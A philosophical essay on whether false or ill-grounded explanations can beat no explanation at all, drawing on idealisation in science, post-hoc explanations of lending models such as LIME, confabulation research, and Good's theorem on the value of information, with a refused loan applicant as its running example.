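An empty explanation can also be true. If the applicant's screen had read "application does not meet our lending criteria", the message would have been true but uninformative, because it applies to any refusal. It might have stopped her asking questions, but it would not have led her to spend a year paying for a car.

### Whether understanding requires truth

The standard example of an idealised explanation is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas to the amount of gas n, where R is a constant. The law assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another, which is untrue of every real gas. But in a hot gas at low pressure, the molecules' size and attraction have so little effect that the law works very well.

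The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which was also deliberately simplified. To reduce computation, its builders assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. People wanted to know who was causing the pollution, and the five-kilometre limit shifted blame from motorways to farms. The model is a borderline case because its builders meant to idealise but ended up misleading people.

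Elgin thinks idealisations show that understanding does not require truth. Physicists know that the ideal gas law is false and do not aim to replace it, so she concludes that falsehoods can be central to scientific understanding if they are "true enough" for the purpose. She adds that people often come to understand more by believing something false. A child who comes to believe that humans descended from apes understands more about evolution than before. Astronomers also made progress when they replaced Copernicus's circular orbits with Kepler's ellipses, although neither theory was quite true.

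Several philosophers have tried to keep the requirement that explanations be true. Michael Strevens argues that an idealisation correctly shows which factors make no difference. When a baseball breaks a window, the players' shouts also shake the glass, but only the ball matters to whether it breaks. On his view, pretending that molecules do not interact is a way of showing that their interactions, like the shouts, make no difference. Kareem Khalifa requires only that the explanation as a whole be approximately true, and treats idealisations as tools that help people reach it. Ross sees a problem with appealing to approximation. Biologists sometimes assume that a population is infinite, and it is hard to see how any finite number could be approximately infinite.

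Sullivan and Khalifa argued together in 2019 that such falsehoods have only practical value. They pointed out that physicists can learn what the gas law shows without pretending anything. A more exact equation, the virial equation, adds correction terms for the interactions between molecules:

PV = nRT (1 + Bn/V + C(n/V)² + …)

B, C and the later coefficients depend on the kind of gas and its temperature. In a thin gas n/V is small, so the corrections shrink towards zero and the equation reduces to the ideal gas law. The calculation shows directly that the interactions hardly matter. Sullivan's later paper repeats the point but gives the idealisation more credit, because the simple law separates what matters from what does not, while readers of the full equation have to work that out themselves.

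None of this helps with the child, since descent from apes is central to the explanation she was given and she cannot know which part to ignore. Ross therefore argues that she learns from the true beliefs that come with the false one. He compares her to a London bartender whose customer, a man from Espoo, says he is from Helsinki. The bartender is wrong about the city but correctly believes that the man is Finnish and used to cold winters. He might have learned nothing from hearing "Espoo". In the same way, the child learns that humans have non-human ancestors and that they changed gradually.

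Ross uses two comparisons to argue that the understanding comes entirely from these true beliefs. In the first, two children both believe in descent from apes, but one thinks the change was gradual and the other thinks it happened overnight. The child who thinks it was gradual clearly understands evolution better. In the second, two children share all the relevant true beliefs, but only one also believes in descent from apes. That child seems to understand evolution no better than the other. The second comparison is the stronger argument, although it is hard to imagine a real child accepting the false sentence and inferring nothing from it.

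In *Abandoning Veritism* (2026), Angela Potochnik agrees with Elgin that idealisations help people understand because they are false. When biologists use game theory to explain why animals or bacteria cooperate, they assume, as a simplification, that a trait spreads in proportion to its success. A model with realistic genetics would be more accurate about one species, but it would hide a pattern that holds across many. Potochnik's best evidence is that scientists keep using idealised models when more accurate ones are available. She accepts that a defender of truth could account for this practice, and she still requires explanations to be accurate in some way. The gas law, for example, has to fit the behaviour of real gases approximately, even though its assumptions about molecules are false.

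Elgin and Ross agree that the child is better off for hearing the falsehood, which is what matters most for comparing a false explanation with none. They disagree about whether the false belief is part of her understanding or only how she got it. Ross's version is more useful in practice, because it implies that people should check which true beliefs a false explanation brings with it. "Debt too high" may have taught the applicant that lenders look at debts, but she probably knew that already. Ross suspects that a false belief reduces understanding only when it keeps out a true one, and the applicant's did this by making her less likely to find out about the postcode.

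### A straight line for a curved model

Post-hoc explanations of machine learning models are often idealised, in that they replace a complicated model with a simple one. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants only on their number of credit accounts. An applicant with n accounts gets 12n − n² points and needs 25 to pass. The score rises up to six accounts and then falls.

An applicant with two accounts scores 20 and fails. To explain why, a developer can try the model on similar applicants. Those with one account score 11 and those with three score 27, so near this applicant each extra account adds about 8 points. The straight line with that slope through the applicant's score is 20 + 8(n − 2), where n is the number of accounts.

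| Accounts | Model's score | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 27 | 28 |
| 6 | 36 | 52 |
| 10 | 20 | 84 |

The line is wrong by only a point near two accounts. A developer would conclude from it that the applicant has "too few accounts", which is a good reason, since a third account would get this applicant the loan. At ten accounts the line is wrong by 64 points and puts a failing applicant far above the pass mark. The two applicants have the same score, but a line drawn for the second would slope the other way, and the right reason would be "too many accounts".

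LIME, an influential post-hoc method, does much the same with many features at once. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) describes the steps. LIME makes copies of an application with changes to details such as salary or total debt, and runs the original model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real application. LIME presents the features that matter most in the linear model as the reasons for the decision.

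### Whether post-hoc explanations are acceptable idealisations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that explanations of this sort "must be wrong". If a simple model matched the original everywhere, the lender could use the simple model instead, so any separate explanation people need must differ from the original somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin thinks that people who cannot tell when it is wrong cannot trust it or the model it explains.

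Even if a simpler model matched all of the original's predictions, explanations based on it could still be false. Rudin imagines a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again, using their age and criminal record but not their race. Because age and record are correlated with race in the data, a simpler model that used race could make nearly the same predictions. Anyone who used it to explain a prediction to a defendant would then falsely give race as the reason. Rudin proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The simpler model would be based on plenty of evidence about the original's outputs but none about how the original reached them, so even a true reason taken from it would be close to ill-grounded.

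Rudin's first argument shows only that the straight line must be wrong for at least one applicant, such as the one with ten accounts. "Too few accounts" could still be right for the applicant with two. A lender can also state one true fact about a decision without copying the whole model, for example that the applicant would have got the loan at another address. The second argument is harder to answer, because an explanation can match the model's decisions without matching its reasons.

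Fleisher defends post-hoc methods against what he calls the rationalization objection, that an explanation produced by a different calculation, which does not always match the original, probably gives no significant understanding of it. He replies that the same reasoning would rule out much of science. The ideal gas law leaves out interactions between real molecules and is only roughly right, but people learn from it. Fleisher gives three signs that a falsehood in a model is an idealisation and not just a mistake: it makes the model simple enough to follow, it flags factors that make no difference, or it focuses attention on one causal pattern among many. He thinks LIME, a post-hoc method, does all three. For example, LIME showed that a program for telling wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background.

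There is also a practical case for simplification. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for software that identifies fake reviews, describes a choice between reasons that are true to the model but that "no one can use" and friendlier stories only weakly connected to what the model did.

Fleisher's comparison with physics is weakest on whether people can tell that an idealisation isn't literally true. A physicist knows not to take a molecule with no size literally, because it is obviously impossible. But if an explanation gives an applicant's postcode no weight, she will take that as a fact about the decision, because nothing about it looks impossible. Fleisher allows that successful uses of these methods may be rare at present. He also says that when a lender owes an applicant a reason, it must be what really drove the decision. His defence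 therefore works much better for developers looking for faults in a model than for lenders giving applicants reasons.

Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows only what these methods aim at, not whether they succeed. She would judge an explanation by its purpose, whether its simplifications suit that purpose, whether it passes a test of what it may distort, and how it is conveyed to the user. The strictest test she suggests requires the simple model to give the same output as the original for every input, and the straight line fails it at ten accounts. Another, closer to Strevens, is to remove the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the decision changes, the explanation has distorted something that mattered. "Debt too high" fails this test because it treats the postcode as irrelevant, when a different postcode would have got the applicant her loan. A looser version requires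 only that a test succeed with some minimum probability. Sullivan thinks this could suit a developer looking for bias, but not a person who wants the actual reason for a decision.

Sullivan knew of no experiment that had used the removal test. She still concluded that LIME and similar methods often fail as idealisations, partly because researchers had made them hide the feature that mattered most. One remedy she considered is to use several imperfect methods together, as chemists use incompatible models of the same bond. But somebody would have to decide how to weigh conflicting answers, and receiving several might only confuse an applicant.

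The same statement can be acceptable as advice but misleading as an explanation. Suppose the postcode was the main reason for a refusal, but paying off the car would have lifted the applicant just over the pass mark. "Pay off your car and you will qualify" would be good advice. Sullivan accepts advice that leaves out the main reason for a decision, so long as the lender makes clear that it is not an explanation. If the lender presented this advice as the reason for the refusal, it would hide the role of the postcode, just as "debt too high" did.

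## Whether an ill-grounded explanation can improve what we know

The child who hears that humans descended from apes gains something, because much of what she infers from it is true. People often explain their own choices with reasons that have no evidence behind them. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti has argued that even this can put them in a better position to learn than giving no reason, though the benefit is less obvious than in the child's case.

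### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence that people give such reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. In a supposed consumer survey, they showed 52 passers-by a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. According to Bortolotti's *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), they mentioned things like softness or colour instead. When the interviewer asked whether position might have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

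Nisbett and Wilson made the discovery by accident, while trying without success to sway people with the smell of the garments. In a planned experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. On average, these pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

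Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little ability to report accurately on their own mental processes. They admitted that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied that an item's position affected their choice to avoid looking silly.

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), raise a more serious doubt. Suppose shoppers look at the stockings from left to right and prefer each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before. If the pairs are identical, they will choose the last. Position affects only the order in which they look. They compare the pairs on quality, so they are correct to give quality as their reason. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced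 the choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related argument, that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding.

Bortolotti distinguishes two ways of being wrong with two invented shoppers. Sylvia chooses the right-hand pair because she believes it is the brightest. She is wrong about the stockings but right about her reason. Roberto chooses the same pair because of its position but later says he chose it for its brightness, so he is wrong about both. Bortolotti assumes that most of the real shoppers were like Roberto, whereas on Newell and Shanks's account many would have been more like Sylvia. She replies that someone could accept their account of the choice and still think that shoppers made up their reasons. The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, but her reply seems right for at least some answers, because a shopper who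 found the last pair no worse than the others has not found it softer.

### Bortolotti's argument

Roberto's answer is an example of confabulation, which Bortolotti defines as sincerely giving an account that lacks the relevant evidence, whether or not the account is true. The term comes from medicine. Bortolotti describes a man with a damaged memory who says he has been married for four months, and believes it, when it has been 30 years. When someone asks how he has four children, he says, again sincerely, that they are adopted, which is also untrue.

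Her everyday examples include a company director who hires Tim over Arya and explains that Tim was more confident and had more experience. In fact the two were equal on both counts, and the director's choice came from a bias that she did not know she had. Her explanation is wrong, and it also leads her to believe something false about Arya. Bortolotti counts both as costs to the director's knowledge. Her case that such an explanation can still be better than none has four steps:

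1. The accurate explanation is unavailable to the person.
2. The ill-grounded explanation supports her sense of being a competent and largely coherent agent, someone who chooses for good reasons and whose choices fit together.
3. People with that sense are more likely to gather, share and correct information.
4. Saying "I don't know" would not have the same effect.

Bortolotti argues that philosophers had considered only the drawbacks of confabulation. She does not claim that people confabulate to get these benefits, or that the benefits cancel the drawbacks.

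### When the real reason is out of reach

Bortolotti adopts the philosopher Ema Sullivan-Bissett's classification of the ways an explanation can be unavailable. An explanation is strictly unavailable if the person cannot access the information it requires. A shopper who has never heard of position effects, for example, cannot discover them by searching her own mind. An explanation is motivationally unavailable if the person has the information but some motive stops her from accepting it. The director may learn about unconscious bias at a training workshop and still refuse to accept that she has it, because she thinks of herself as fair.

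A true explanation is explanatorily unavailable to someone if she has met it but dismisses it as irrelevant or absurd. Bortolotti's example is an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which people read about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception and remain close. Most people called this wrong and then struggled to say why. Some mentioned inbreeding or damage to the relationship, though the story ruled out both. Haidt thinks that disgust produced the judgement. A participant who hears this may find it incredible that a moral view could come from disgust, and insist that she was following a principle.

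Blaming the shopper would be unfair. In a reply to Bortolotti's post *Confabulatory explanations*, a reader suggests that people are obliged to know only what they are able to know. But the reader adds that people can also be negligent, and mentions the shipowner described by the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford. The owner has doubts about his old ship, talks himself out of them, and collects the insurance when it sinks with its passengers. Clifford held him guilty even though he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had.

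The director after her workshop is a good deal like the shipowner. She has been told what might be wrong and could test it, for instance by having a colleague remove the names from the next set of CVs. To call the truth "unavailable" to her describes her state of mind but does little to excuse it. Bortolotti agreed with the reader that it would be difficult to establish which explanations are unavailable, and in what sense. The first step of her argument is therefore safest for trivial choices like stockings, where the shopper could hardly have known better. (Whether it could cover a lender that is able to investigate its own model is a further question.)

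### Whether feeling competent helps people learn

Giving reasons probably makes people feel competent. The director comes to see herself as someone who values experience, which makes sense of her past decisions and may guide later ones. Bortolotti thinks neither the accurate explanation nor "I don't know" would do as much for her self-image. Bortolotti also describes a retired woman with dementia who says she spent the morning at the office. The claim is false, but it keeps a conversation going and preserves something true about the woman's past.

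The next step in the argument, that feeling competent leads people to learn more, needs evidence, and Bortolotti cites several lines of psychological research. In one study, by Wells and Iyengar, graduates looking for work who played down how much their preferences shifted felt better and were more likely to get desirable job offers. Other research links a high opinion of oneself with persistence, better planning and better problem-solving. These are mostly measures of success rather than knowledge. A person can pursue a goal energetically and learn very little, particularly if the goal is to prove herself right. As Bortolotti describes them, none of these studies compared people who made up a reason with people who admitted that they had none.

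Some evidence also suggests that giving reasons can do harm. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) suggest that thinking about the reasons for a feeling can be disruptive. A person who likes a painting by Monet may find it hard to say why, so she settles for reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible. In several experiments, people who had to give reasons for their attitudes then reported different attitudes. Bortolotti sees a possible benefit in that people may later start to base their choices on the reasons they gave. But if those reasons were only the easiest to put into words, the later choices may not be better.

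Her more direct argument is that a stated reason gives other people something to challenge. If the director tells the hiring panel that Tim has more experience, a colleague can show her from the two CVs that he doesn't. This can happen, but only if the reason is false about something that others can check. Bortolotti imagines another shopper, Freya, who picks a nightgown because of its position but says she chose it for its softness, and it really is the softest. Bortolotti considers this confabulation less harmful because Freya acquires no false belief about the nightgown. But for the same reason, a friend who feels the fabric will agree with her, and Freya will never find out why she chose it. So the least harmful confabulations are also the ones that other people are least likely to correct. In a later post, *Confabulation*, Bortolotti acknowledges that the reasons given for hiring Tim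 make the bias harder to detect.

Bortolotti thinks that whether "I don't know" would have been worse than a confabulation depends on how people take it. If they hear "there is an answer, but I don't know what it is", she accepts that it would encourage at least as much discussion as a confabulation. If they hear "I chose at random", there is nothing left to discuss. This is a large concession, because a director who said that she preferred Tim and couldn't say why would probably make a conscientious panel look at the decision again. The fourth step then rests mainly on the claim that "I don't know" does less for the speaker's sense of competence, and there is little evidence that this sense leads to knowledge.

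Bortolotti's better reply is that people who confabulate don't realise that they don't know, so they haven't turned down the honest option of saying "I don't know". That is a good reason not to accuse them of dishonesty, but it doesn't show that they are better off than if they had realised that they didn't know.

### Epistemic innocence

Bortolotti calls some faulty beliefs "epistemically innocent" ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge). In *Epistemic Benefits of Elaborated and Systematized Delusions in Schizophrenia* (2015), she counts a delusion as epistemically innocent if it meets two conditions. Adopting it must significantly help the person acquire, keep or use knowledge at that time, and there must be no other hypothesis available to them then that would give the same benefit.

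Early in a psychotic illness, ordinary events can seem to have a meaning that the person can't identify. In one of Bortolotti's examples, a man sees a dog raise its paw in front of a church and concludes that God has sent him a message. The belief ends a long period of anxious puzzlement. On one theory, it also frees his attention to return to learning about the rest of his surroundings. He may be unable to think of another explanation. In a study by Freeman and colleagues, three quarters of patients with delusions could offer no alternative explanation for their experiences. Bortolotti admits that part of her case is speculative, in particular the suggestion that a sense of coherence makes such people more curious. She also grants that the delusion shapes how they interpret later experiences.

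The word "innocence" comes from criminal law. Suppose Ann hits Ben because it is the only way to stop him from setting off a bomb. She has a defence because she chose the lesser of two evils. Lawyers call this a justification, as distinct from an excuse such as lack of criminal intent. For Bortolotti, a belief's innocence is only a reason to judge someone less severely for holding it. The belief can still lack justification in the philosopher's sense, which requires good grounds for thinking it true. The man's relief, for example, is no evidence that God sent the dog.

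The comparison with Ann also has an important limit, because her blow did more good than harm and an innocent belief may not. Stopping a bomb is worth more than Ben's injury, but the two conditions for innocence require only that a belief's benefit be significant. Bortolotti herself says that the costs may still be greater. Showing that an explanation is innocent therefore does not show that it is better than none.

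Bortolotti's *Confabulation* reports an objection by the philosopher Elly Vintiadis. A woman whose partner beats her explains that he had too much to drink, or that all couples fight. The explanation protects her from a growing sense of helplessness. Because she thinks nothing is out of the ordinary, she talks about it, so somebody could tell her that this is abuse. The explanation therefore seems to qualify as innocent. But in a society where men commonly beat women, her friends may well agree that all couples fight, and then the explanation has only helped to hide what is happening to her. Andrew Spear raised a similar worry about gaslighting, in which one person manipulates another into doubting her own judgement.

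Bortolotti replies that irrational beliefs have only a potential for innocence, and that whether a particular belief is innocent depends on the person's state of mind, the evidence available to them and the people around them. This answers the charge that her account approves of the woman's excuses. It also makes the account much less general, because we can't use it to predict whether an ill-grounded explanation will help anybody until we know who will hear it and what they are likely to say.

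A reader of the same post describes politicians who supply ready-made reasons to their followers, who can then always answer a challenge without thinking about it. The reader calls this confabulation by proxy, and Bortolotti agrees that it happens. The refused loan applicant also got her reason from someone else. If she repeats "debt too high" to her friends, they will probably accept it, because none of them has seen the lender's model. Her answer gives them no particular reason to think of her postcode.

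### Pritchard's conditions

Pritchard (2017), in *Epistemically useful false beliefs*, considers more generally whether false beliefs can help people to know things. Some cases are easy, as when two mistakes in a sum cancel out and give the right answer. To exclude these, Pritchard requires the benefit to be long-term and to arise systematically from the false belief itself, not from luck or outside help. The person must also really believe the falsehood, and the benefit must be to knowledge, not merely to happiness. He does not measure this benefit by counting true beliefs, since one deep truth about physics is worth more than the truth about how many hairs are on somebody's head.

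Pritchard then considers some promising candidates for useful false beliefs and rejects them. Scientists who use the ideal gas law do not believe that it is strictly true. People often judge the size of a foreign city by whether they have heard of it, which works fairly well because they know so little, not because they believe something false. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that all inquiry rests on certainties that nobody can argue for. Pritchard agrees that these might be useful even if false, but denies that they are beliefs in the ordinary sense, because people would keep them after learning that they had no grounds for them. He concludes that the prospects for useful false beliefs are poor, though he has not ruled them out.

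Confabulation is not among his candidates, but it would probably fail his test. Almost any respectable reason would have made the director feel competent, so the benefit does not come from what she falsely believes about Tim and Arya. The benefit would also probably fade as she made more hiring mistakes.

However, Pritchard's test is stricter than we need if the alternative is no explanation. He discusses a pupil who leaves a first lesson on evolution believing that humans literally are monkeys. A good teacher may let this pass for a while so as not to discourage her. Pritchard accepts that the false belief is useful in the short term, but says it will hold her back if nobody corrects it. If somebody does correct it, she has gained from it, and she may be better off than if the teacher had told her nothing.

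Pritchard's treatment of Newtonian mechanics has a similar gap. He imagines a scientist who believes Newton's principles without realising that they fail for very small things. He agrees that in the short term she is better off than someone with no beliefs about mechanics, but objects that her beliefs will eventually close off other theories, and that a more accurate picture would be far better. The second objection compares her with someone who knows the truth rather than with someone who has no beliefs about mechanics. If she only ever studies objects of ordinary size, she may remain better off than the person without such beliefs for her whole career, even apart from any practical use she makes of them. Pritchard would put this down to luck, because her principles would have misled her if she had applied them more widely, but even if he is right, she would still have been better off with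 them than without.

### Explaining as an activity

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2015) offer a different defence of false explanations in *Inference to the Best Explanation (IBE) Versus Explaining for the Best Inference*. They argue that the act of trying to explain something can improve a person's later judgements, even if her explanation is wrong.

Their main evidence is an experiment with young children by Walker and colleagues. Each child saw three blocks. The first set off a toy, the second looked the same but didn't set it off, and the third looked different but did. The experimenter then revealed a hidden part inside the first block and asked which of the other two was more likely to have the same part. Younger children tend to choose by appearance, while older children and adults tend to choose by what the blocks do. Children who had to explain why each block did or did not set off the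 toy were more likely to choose the other block that set it off. No one told them whether their explanations were right.

Children who explained the toy's behaviour mainly by the look of the blocks chose the block that worked 53% of the time, even though by their own theory they should have chosen the lookalike. Children who did not have to explain chose it 40% of the time. The rate was 63% among children who mainly said what kind of thing the block was. It was 88% among those who gave a different type of explanation each time or mostly could not guess, but there were only four of them. Another group chose the working block 45% of the time, barely more than the children who did not have to explain. The groups are so small that the pattern is only suggestive.

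Other experiments suggest how explaining might help. Children asked to explain a set of gears were better afterwards at choosing a gear that would make it run, but worse at remembering the missing gear's colour, apparently because they had attended to what mattered for the mechanism. Adults who had to explain why some invented robots belonged together described the robots' feet as "pointy" or "flat" instead of naming exact shapes, and adults in a similar task made more comparisons between robots. Explaining can also expose a mistake. Chi and colleagues found that students reading about the circulation of the blood often explained it to themselves wrongly, with no apparent harm to their learning, and suggested that a student who has put a wrong idea into words is more likely to notice when the next sentence contradicts it.

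That last benefit requires a correct next sentence, and the applicant has no textbook on her lender's model. The other benefits go to the person who does the explaining, and she did none. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo mention a later study by Chi and colleagues in which students who only listened to a tutor's explanations did not learn more. They also distinguish their claim from the view that simply having an explanation is valuable whether or not it is true, and they do not defend that view. If anything, their argument is a reason to prefer no explanation to a ready-made false one. If her screen had shown no reason, the applicant might have tried to work out why the lender refused her and compared her case with a colleague's.

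She might also have settled on a wrong answer of her own. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo accept that false explanations may only rarely do more good than harm, and that explaining sometimes makes learning worse. In experiments by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), people learned to sort examples into categories, and some had to explain why each example belonged in its category. Explaining led them to look for a broad pattern. When the pattern had exceptions, they overgeneralised and learned less well than people who had not explained, partly because they kept basing judgements on a false explanation. A lender's model has many such exceptions if the postcode counts heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against the next. An applicant who reasoned carefully from her own refusal and her colleague's loan could easily find a rule that fitted both cases but very few others.

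## When a false explanation leads to better action

An applicant who is given a false reason for being refused a loan can still get one by acting on it. She may be told that she was refused because of her debts when they played no part in the decision. But a year of steady payments on her car could improve her repayment record, which the model does take into account, and get her the loan. She would never learn that the reason was false, and would have little cause to mind. Whether a false reason is worth having in practice depends on how likely she is to succeed by acting on it and on what she would have done without it.

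### What the reason has to beat

To compare the outcomes using invented numbers, suppose the loan is worth 100 to the applicant, in units that cover both money and trouble. If the lender gives no reason, she investigates by ringing the lender, asking for her records and comparing notes with colleagues. This costs her 10 and gets her the loan 60% of the time, so her average gain is 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50.

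If the lender does give a reason, she pays off the car instead, at a cost of 30. Let r be her chance of then getting the loan, and b the value of the comfort of having a reason. The reason is worth 100r − 30 + b. This is better than silence if it is more than 50, so r must be greater than 0.8 − b/100. Leaving comfort aside, paying off the car has to get her the loan more than 80% of the time.

That standard is demanding, but it assumes the applicant would have investigated if she had been given no reason. An applicant who has no time to investigate, or whose lender never answers the telephone, gains nothing from being given no reason. For her, the reason is worth acting on whenever r is above 0.3.

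| Chance r that acting on the reason works | Value of acting on it | Compared with investigating | Compared with giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −10 | −60 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | −30 | +20 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 0 | +50 |
| 0.9 | 60 | +10 | +60 |

At r = 0.5, the same false reason leaves a persistent applicant 30 worse off and a discouraged one 20 better off. A lender who gave it to a large group of applicants would help them on average only if fewer than 40% would otherwise have investigated.

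r is the chance that the action works, which can be much higher or lower than the chance that the explanation is true. Paying off the car may help for reasons that have nothing to do with debt. And if the screen had correctly given her postcode as the reason, she would have had grounds for a complaint but no practical way to change the score, since few people move house to get a loan.

Comfort can make up the difference, but at r = 0.5 she would need to value it at 30, nearly a third of the loan, to be as well off as with silence. She may also lose that comfort when the lender refuses her again.

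The calculation slightly undervalues the false reason because it allows her only one attempt. If she would investigate after a second refusal, with the same prospects as before, the reason is worth 100r − 30 + 50(1 − r), or 50r + 20. It is now better than silence if r is above 0.6. But she would have to treat the second refusal as evidence against the reason, and she might easily conclude instead that her debts were still too high.

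### Good's theorem and misplaced trust

An applicant who knew that r was 0.5 would lose nothing by seeing the reason, because she would ignore it, investigate, and end up with the same 50 as before. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this. Free information cannot lower the value a person should expect if she interprets it correctly and then chooses the action with the highest expected value.

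Good was trying to explain why people should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that others had reached the same answer earlier, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931. One of Hosiasson's examples is a card lying face down. The chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. But someone who spots a mark on its back, and knows that only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, should say 1/5. Both figures are correct on the evidence behind them, but Good's answer is that a gambler should prefer the second because she can expect to win at least as much with it as with the first.

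The proof rests on one inequality. Let k be a message she might receive, P(k) its probability, and U(a, k) the expected value of taking action a when the message is k. Then

max over a of [ Σ P(k) U(a, k) ] ≤ Σ P(k) [ max over a of U(a, k) ]

The left side is the value of choosing an action before reading the message and keeping to it. The right side is the value of reading the message first and then choosing. Suppose the applicant's screen is equally likely to show "missed payments" or "debt too high". Acting on the first leads to a loan 90% of the time, acting on the second does so only 10% of the time, and acting on either costs 30. If she decides in advance to act on whatever appears, she gets 60 half the time and −20 half the time, an average of 20. If she decides in advance to investigate, she gets 50. If she reads the screen first, she can act on "missed payments" for 60 and investigate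 when it shows "debt too high" for 50, an average of 55. She cannot do worse by reading first, because she can still make the choice she would have made in advance.

The theorem can still apply when an explanation is false, because the person learns the true fact that the explanation was given. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth considers only true information, because false information can obviously make people worse off. But Neth also describes a stranger at a racecourse who offers an opinion about which horse will win. The gambler learns only what the stranger says, and the stranger may be lying or clueless. Similarly, the applicant learns only that her screen shows "debt too high". If she knew how often such messages led to loans, the falsehood could not harm her. The harm comes from misplaced trust, as when she acts as if r were 0.9 and it is really 0.5.

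In *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, the economist Luca Braghieri (2023) analyses what happens when people misjudge messages in this way. He imagines a driver outside a German car park who sees signs reading *Einfahrt* (entrance) and *Ausfahrt* (exit). If she knows that she has no German, she can stop and look the words up, but if she wrongly thinks she knows them, she may drive in through the exit and hit an oncoming car. Because the mistaken driver's own opinion of how useful the signs were is no guide to their value, Braghieri values a message by the actual probabilities of the outcomes when people act on their mistaken beliefs.

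On this measure a message can have negative value, and trusting it too much is more dangerous than trusting it too little. In the simplest case, with two possible states of the world and two possible messages, a message is certain to do no harm in any decision only if the person's new belief lies between the true chance before the message and the true chance after it. Suppose paying off a car helps 40% of refused applicants, and 50% of those who are told that their debts are too high. An applicant who puts the chance anywhere between 40% and 50% will investigate and lose nothing. One who jumps to 90% will pay off the car and lose 30. Trusting a message too little can mean missing a gain. If the true chance after the message were 90% and she believed it was only 70%, she would investigate, missing a gain of 10 but still doing as well as she would have without the message. Experiments on AI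 advice measure how often people trust it too much.

People who cannot rely on themselves to interpret a message correctly may therefore do better without it. Neth argues that Good's proof requires a person to be certain that she will update her beliefs correctly, and that few people should be certain of this. A gambler who knows that she is easily charmed may be right to walk away from the stranger. Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, argues that free evidence may not be worth gathering even for people who update correctly, if their inquiry is biased in certain ways. Neth also mentions that, as Good pointed out in 1974, the argument does not work for someone deciding whether another person should have the information, so it does not apply to a lender deciding what to put on the applicant's screen.

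### A map of the wrong mountains

A favourite story about a useful false belief is set in the First World War. The medical researcher Oscar Hechter published it in 1972 and credited it to Albert Szent-Györgyi, a Hungarian biochemist who had served in that war. A young lieutenant in the Alps sent out a scouting party, and it snowed for two days. He had given the men up for dead when they walked back into camp. They told him that they had also given up hope until one of them found a map in his pocket. Now confident that they could get back, they made camp, waited for the snow to stop and returned. The lieutenant asked to see the map and found that it showed the Pyrenees rather than the Alps.

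Gelman (2012), in *"Any old map will do" meets "God is in every leaf of every tree"*, traces how the story then changed. Hechter had used it to make the point that a wrong model can give researchers the confidence to get started. In 1977 the Czech immunologist and poet Miroslav Holub turned it into a poem, which also credited Szent-Györgyi. In 1982 the American organisation theorist Karl Weick and a co-author printed nearly the same words as prose, without mentioning Holub. They presented the story as a real incident in Switzerland, though Switzerland was neutral and Hungarian troops fought in the Alps against Italy. Weick later told the story to a Wall Street executive, and by then the moral was "when you are lost, any old map will do". In a 1998 talk, Weick extended the moral to stories, saying that any old story would do to help people out of their puzzles.

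Thomas Basbøll, a writing consultant at Copenhagen Business School, helped to uncover the copying. In *Karl Weick and I* (2006), he prints the two texts one after the other, and they match almost word for word. Weick replied that he had lost the original and reconstructed it as best he could, and that he would do nothing differently now except add a footnote saying "source unknown".

The change of moral matters more here than the plagiarism, because the two versions support different claims. In Hechter's version, the map mainly keeps the men from despairing. They sit out the storm, which is sensible with any map or none. A false belief that leads people to do something sensible can have a high r. In Holub's version, the soldiers also say they used the map to find their bearings. If so, they navigated one mountain range with a map of another, and nothing in the story explains how that could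 work except by luck.

It is also doubtful that any of it happened. Basbøll found no trace of the story in Szent-Györgyi's own writings, and Gelman and Basbøll (2014), in *When do stories work?*, say that nobody has satisfactorily tested it. They invented two other endings to show why the story would prove little even if it were true. In one, a search party finds the soldiers at the bottom of a ravine with the map. In the other, nobody sees the soldiers again, and this version could never circulate because all the witnesses are dead.

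Some made-up figures show how badly this can mislead. Suppose that 100 lost patrols each find a wrong map and 20 get back, while 100 others have no map and 30 get back. Ten more patrols died because of the maps, but anyone who collects stories about wrong maps will hear 20 accounts of survival. They won't have the figure for patrols without a map, which corresponds to the applicant's 50 for silence.

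A reader of Gelman's post defended Weick's advice, drawing on experience in Silicon Valley, where a company can fail if it spends too long analysing its options. The reader thought a leader should sometimes toss a coin and then show great confidence in the result. Basbøll agreed that this was sometimes true, but objected that Weick offers no way to tell when a false map will do and when it will lead people off a cliff.

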